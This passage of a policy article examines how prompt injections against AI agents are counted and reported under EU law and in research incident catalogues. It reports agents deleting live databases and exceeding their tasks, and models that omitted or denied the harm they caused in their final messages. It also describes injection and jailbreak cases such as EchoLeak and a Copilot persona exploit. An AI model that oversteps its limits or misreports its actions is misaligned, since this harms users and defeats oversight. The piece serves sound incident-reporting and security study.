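Article 73(9) reduces duplicate reporting. If providers of systems on the high-risk list are already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, the Act requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this to AI systems for critical infrastructure, because NIS2 covers the same sectors, and to banks and insurers that report major IT incidents under DORA. If an injection made a bank's credit-scoring system fail, the bank would report the failure under DORA. It would report under the AI Act only if, for instance, the system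 had rejected large numbers of people because of their ethnicity.

This makes the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure puzzling. Suppose planted text makes an AI system at a power company wreck a substation that will take years to replace. The Commission's draft classifies this as a serious incident, but elsewhere it limits reports about such systems to violations of fundamental rights. On that reading, the deadline would apply to very few incidents. Article 73(9) itself limits reporting only for providers who are themselves subject to equivalent rules. A software vendor that sells to the power company may not be subject to such rules, and would then have two days to report.

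Medical devices have a similar limit, because their makers already report injuries under the medical device rules. No such limit applies to toys or lifts, so a provider may have to report the same injury twice. The Omnibus removes most machinery from Article 73 but requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

No general rule yet coordinates Article 73 with the GDPR or the Cyber Resilience Act. If the hidden text had leaked the applicants' CVs, the supermarket chain might have to notify a data protection authority, the Dutch company might have to file both an Article 73 report and a report of an exploited flaw, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office. The Commission has promised to explain how these duties interact.

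## What incident catalogues count and what reports should contain

Official statistics don't yet show how often prompt injections and jailbreaks cause harm. California's first annual figures are not due until 2027, and the breach statistics of Spain's data protection agency don't show how many attackers used AI. Anyone who wants numbers has to rely on catalogues that researchers and international organizations build from news stories, company statements and published research. These catalogues use different definitions of an incident, and some count a researcher's demonstration the same as a real theft.

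### How ROGUE-AI collected its incidents

In November 2026 a team at Texas A&M University published *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, as part of a project called ROGUE-AI. The catalogue counts an event if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. It includes a researcher's demonstration if it worked on a product already available to users, but not if it worked only on a research prototype.

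AI agents did most of the collecting. In six rounds of web searches, they found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then compared each with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two was described in a headline as an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster attributed the deletion to human error after an investigation.

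The team then removed incidents that weren't caused by a choice the agent made, such as failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, and those it could reproduce only by training a model, which left 199. Two models from different companies labeled each incident's root cause and whether there was an attacker, and a third model settled most disagreements. One author read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with both labels every time. Agreement was lower when another model labeled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without access to the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones about the attacker in 66 incidents and about the root cause in 55, so the figures below could easily be off by a few.

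Planted instructions were the most common root cause, with 82 incidents, or 41%. The next most common causes were agents taking drastic steps without a check (27), going beyond their task (27) and acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (25). The labeling rules tilt the count slightly toward prompt injection because the team records only the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent with far too much access obeys a stranger's email, the team records the email as the cause and not the excess access.

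The picture changes when we separate the incidents by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Evidence | Incidents | Prompt injections | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstrations on products | 89 | 76 | 1 |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 2 | 62 |
| Vendors' evaluations and threat reports | 38 | 4 | 27 |

Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations but only 3% of the cases in which someone was harmed. The most common harm in those 72 cases was data loss, which occurred in 32 of them. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, and no attacker was involved.

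The split affects which incidents the laws covered so far could make reportable. If a reporting duty triggered only by harm had applied to all 199 incidents, it could have covered the 72 in the wild and perhaps a few from the last group, but hardly any of the 76 demonstrated injections. A duty to report attacks would have missed the 62 accidents, though the GDPR could cover some of them.

### Why the number of real injections is probably too low

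People notice a deleted database almost at once and often complain about it in public, but they are much more likely to miss a leak like EchoLeak. A catalogue of public reports will therefore include most of the conspicuous deletions but few of the thefts that are hard to detect. Nobody can say how many thefts are missing, because people don't report leaks they haven't noticed.

The catalogue also provides little information about jailbreaks. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce text, because the agent has to act through a tool. It also excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, which probably rules out the 2025 case in which spies used a jailbroken Claude.

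Injections make up a high share of demonstrations because security researchers look for attacks and publish what they find. Bounty programs also reward attacks that reach another user's data. Researchers have much less reason to spend a month finding out whether an agent might delete the wrong folder.

The figures also don't measure risk, because nobody knows how many agents were running. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more prone to mistakes, but it is at least as likely that many more people were using them or that journalists had become more interested in such incidents.

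There is some evidence that real injections are less common than the demonstrations suggest. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline with made-up data and ran five current models through them. In 12 replications of injection attacks on real products, including EchoLeak, the models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. But these were published attacks, which developers have had time to defend against. The October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and their co-authors found that attackers who adapt to a defense do far better. One of the five models also did worse on injections generally, causing harm in 28% of its sessions with untrusted instructions.

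### Criminals who are preparing to use injections

Criminals have started to take an interest in prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, by the security firm Proofpoint, describes sellers on closed criminal forums advertising tools that produce injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them, and Proofpoint calls the methods experimental. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, but it says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research, and that criminals have had little reason to switch while tricking people remains so effective.

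Injections are also turning up on ordinary web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on studies by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages crawled each month, concentrating on sites such as blogs and forums. Summarizing the results in April 2026, SecurityWeek reported that malicious attempts were increasing, but that many injections were harmless and the malicious ones were still unsophisticated.

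A planted instruction on a web page is only an attempt. It would enter the ROGUE-AI catalogue if an agent read it and did something harmful, and someone then publicly reported the harm. Cline's unauthorized release and the transfer that Grok relayed became known partly because anyone could see the results. If the new tools work mainly by stealing data, attacks could increase considerably before recorded incidents do.

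### Where another agent catalogue draws the line

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Each needs a source that the team could open and a quotation that supports it. The registry excludes generic text-only jailbreaks unless a concrete security or safety control failed. (The team's employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents, which the paper acknowledges as a conflict of interest.)

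The registry's most useful rule is to record how an event became public separately from whether it harmed anyone. Harm counts as "realized" only if a real party experienced a real consequence. The registry lists EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
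| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The five exceptions in the last two rows are a good test of the rule. In one research demonstration, code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part, so the research itself affected real victims. Another record, apparently the Cline case, is filed under responsible disclosure, but it concerns an exposed release token that someone used to publish an unauthorized version of a package. A flaw can begin as a researcher's finding and later become an incident, so a catalogue that gave each event only one label would leave out either the finding or the incident.

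The registry also casts doubt on how far we can generalize from ROGUE-AI's 62 incidents without an attacker. The fairest comparison is with the registry's 81 records of realized harm from generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted. Only 34 of these (42%) were failures without an attacker, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. The two catalogues' different rules probably explain much of the gap. The registry goes back further and has a category for misuse, while ROGUE-AI leaves out malicious owners and counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately.

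Both figures also depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative agent acted, 75 come from one independent research website. Excluding that site raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail or to rank vendors.

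### How the OECD monitor labels Copilot flaws

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers all kinds of AI and draws on news articles. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models label each event, and each article about it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the articles get different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. Under the OECD's definitions, a flaw that only researchers have exploited would normally be a hazard.

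Articles about the same event often receive different labels. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, the researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated ways to turn Microsoft's Copilot against its users. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024) lists 13 articles under this event. The monitor labels seven of them as incidents, including The Register's, and four as hazards, including those from Wired and Dark Reading. The other two are about whether calling a product "AI" puts customers off. The monitor counts the event as a whole as an incident, although the article labels differ largely because the outlets described the same talk differently.

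In June 2026 the monitor recorded SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw found by the security firm Varonis. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) says only that the flaw could have let an attacker take data. But the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says the flaw "was patched after being exploited" and treats this as proof of harm. A patch does not prove that a flaw was exploited, since Microsoft also patched EchoLeak and said that nobody had exploited it.

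It is harder to classify a 2025 flaw that let people open sensitive files through Copilot without leaving a trace in the audit log. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) states that no direct harm is reported but still calls the event an incident. Without reported harm, the event seems to fit the definition of a hazard. But customers' logs were incomplete, which arguably already harmed any company that must keep proper records.

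The OECD's incident monitor uses the hazard label when an article discusses a risk in general terms, as in *AI-Integrated Browsers Expose Users to Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). It tends to label a specific demonstration of the same weakness an incident. The monitor can also merge unrelated events. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines the Reprompt flaw in Copilot with sexualized images that Grok made of women and minors, so the two failures add only one to the total.

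Each entry has a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and readers who open an entry can see its reasoning and disagree. The totals alone can be misleading. Even the experts whose proposals for agent reports appear below plot the monitor's count as the total number of AI incidents.

### Jailbreaks and security incidents that fall between the lists

The OECD monitor also covers cases where a chatbot causes harm through text alone, which the agent catalogues leave out. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) describes how people used prompts to make Copilot adopt a godlike persona and demand obedience. According to the entry, this caused psychological distress.

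The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers fill from press reports, also includes a wide range of events. It lists a student's 2023 prompt injection that got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, although Microsoft's current rules don't classify extracting those instructions as a vulnerability.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons from nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It covers only safety and rights incidents and excludes security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the AI system, though it notes that the two can be related. That scope would exclude a prompt injection that steals files but could well include a jailbroken chatbot that helps someone plan a bombing, because the paper's examples of harm include help with planning explosives attacks. The agent catalogues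 do roughly the reverse, counting the injection and leaving out the chatbot.

This is reasonable for a study, which needs a limited scope. It becomes a problem if governments divide their reporting systems the same way, because a company whose agent followed a stranger's instructions and injured a customer could then argue to each office that the other was responsible for the incident.

### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

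Even a perfect count would show only that something went wrong. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues published a list of what a report should record when someone compromises an AI agent. Two editors compiled it from the views of 23 experts at universities and companies. The list is preliminary, and nobody has yet tried it on a large number of real incidents.

For a simple AI system, the input and output are often enough for an investigator. With an agent, both may look harmless. The accountant in the first example asked for a summary of the morning's messages and may well have received a good one. The theft of the tax file happened between the request and the summary, so neither would show it.

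The 17 items on the list are mostly ways of recovering what happened in between:

- **Context:** the messages between the user and the agent, the text of the agent's reasoning, and the origin of any outside material it read.
- **Memory and data:** everything the agent read and every change it wrote.
- **Tools:** which tools it could use, which ones it did use, what it asked them to do and what they returned.
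- **Permissions and autonomy:** whose identity it acted under, where its makers had drawn the limits of trust, and how freely it could act and did act.
- **Delegation:** who or what gave it the task, and the messages it exchanged with other agents.

Several of these items cover both what was possible and what occurred. If the accountant's assistant could send mail without approval, the firm's settings are part of the cause. If it needed approval and the accountant clicked "approve" without looking, the report should show that as well. Identity matters for a similar reason. An assistant that acts with the accountant's permissions can open every file the accountant can, while one with a separate account might have access only to the calendar.

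The strongest reason to keep logs for a long time is that an assistant's memory can delay the effects of an attack. Suppose an email in January leaves false bank details in an assistant's memory, and the assistant uses them to pay an invoice in September. The request and the payment both look normal, and the email that supplied the false details is eight months old. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this minimum may be too short for a compromise that builds up slowly.

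The ROGUE-AI experiments are independent evidence that reports should be detailed. The five models failed to reproduce the harm in 51 of the team's 108 replications. Eleven of those 51 failed because the public report had left out a detail of the product, and 8 of the 11 worked once the team added it. In several injection cases, the missing detail was how the product displayed the agent's answer. That detail was central to EchoLeak, but the experts' list has no obvious place for it, so the list may need another item.

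The experiments also show why investigators shouldn't rely on the agent's account alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 49 sessions and omitted or denied it in 18.

### Comparison with a breach form and a vulnerability entry

Existing reports ask for very different information. The table compares the list with what the GDPR requires in a breach notification and what a CVE entry normally contains:

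| Information | Breach notification | CVE entry | Agent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and records affected | Yes, approximately | No | No |
| Consequences and response | Yes | No | No |
| Affected product | Not required | Yes | Tools and their versions |
| What the agent read, and its origin | Not required | No | Yes |
| What the agent could do and did | Not required | No | Yes |
| On whose authority it acted | Not required | No | Yes |

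For the insurer that lost 3,000 customer files through Copilot, a breach notification would give the authority the number of people at risk, but might not show that a stranger's email had caused the leak. A CVE entry would identify the product and the type of flaw. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that EchoLeak was classed as "information disclosure", a label that also fits many flaws unrelated to AI. Only the agent report would connect the email, the files and the answer that leaked them.

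An agent report leaves out who was harmed and what anyone did about it, so the other two would still be needed. But the same records would help the insurer fill in its breach form. A complete list of the data that Copilot read is the best way to find out whether the criminal got 300 files or 3,000.

The insurer probably couldn't complete such a report alone, because Microsoft would hold much of the context and all the information about the model's internal workings. A law that adopted the experts' list would have to assign each item to a company, or the customer would be responsible for logs it has never seen.

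### How the reports themselves could do harm

A full record of an agent's work is dangerous if stolen. The accountant's report would contain the client's tax file, the stranger's email and perhaps the password or access token the assistant used. Anyone who stole it would get the same data as the original thief, and possibly access to the system. An investigator needs to know which token the agent used, but the report can identify the token without containing it.

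Pustozerova and colleagues describe some less obvious risks. If a company has a duty to report incidents, an attacker might break in mainly to force confidential information into the report. If an authority publishes only totals, a competitor could submit fake reports and work out details of someone else's incident from how the totals change. An attacker who knows which fields a report contains can design an attack that leaves no trace in them, and a compromised agent might alter its own logs.

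A report on a prompt injection may have to include the injected text, and if the authority uses an AI agent to sort thousands of reports, the agent could follow the instructions in that text. Cline's triage bot was exposed to the same risk because it read whatever strangers wrote to it.

The experts suggest separating the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. The company would keep detailed, tamper-evident logs. What it disclosed would depend on whether the report was for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the attack or for a court. Standard reports would use broad categories instead of free text, so that rare details don't identify the victim.

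That protects privacy, but it would remove the kind of detail the ROGUE-AI team had to add before its replications worked. A category such as "data leak through an email assistant" would help an authority count cases and notice patterns, but it wouldn't let anyone test whether another product has the same weakness. A sensible compromise would be to require a short standard report for every case and let the authority request the full logs in a few.

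Companies will still hesitate to hand over logs that could get them fined. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its failures and punish the companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages honest reports. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation as a partial counterexample. Its rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and limit the punishment of people who report their own mistakes. But those protections were designed for accidents, and a company that reports a prompt injection may still be fined for poor security.
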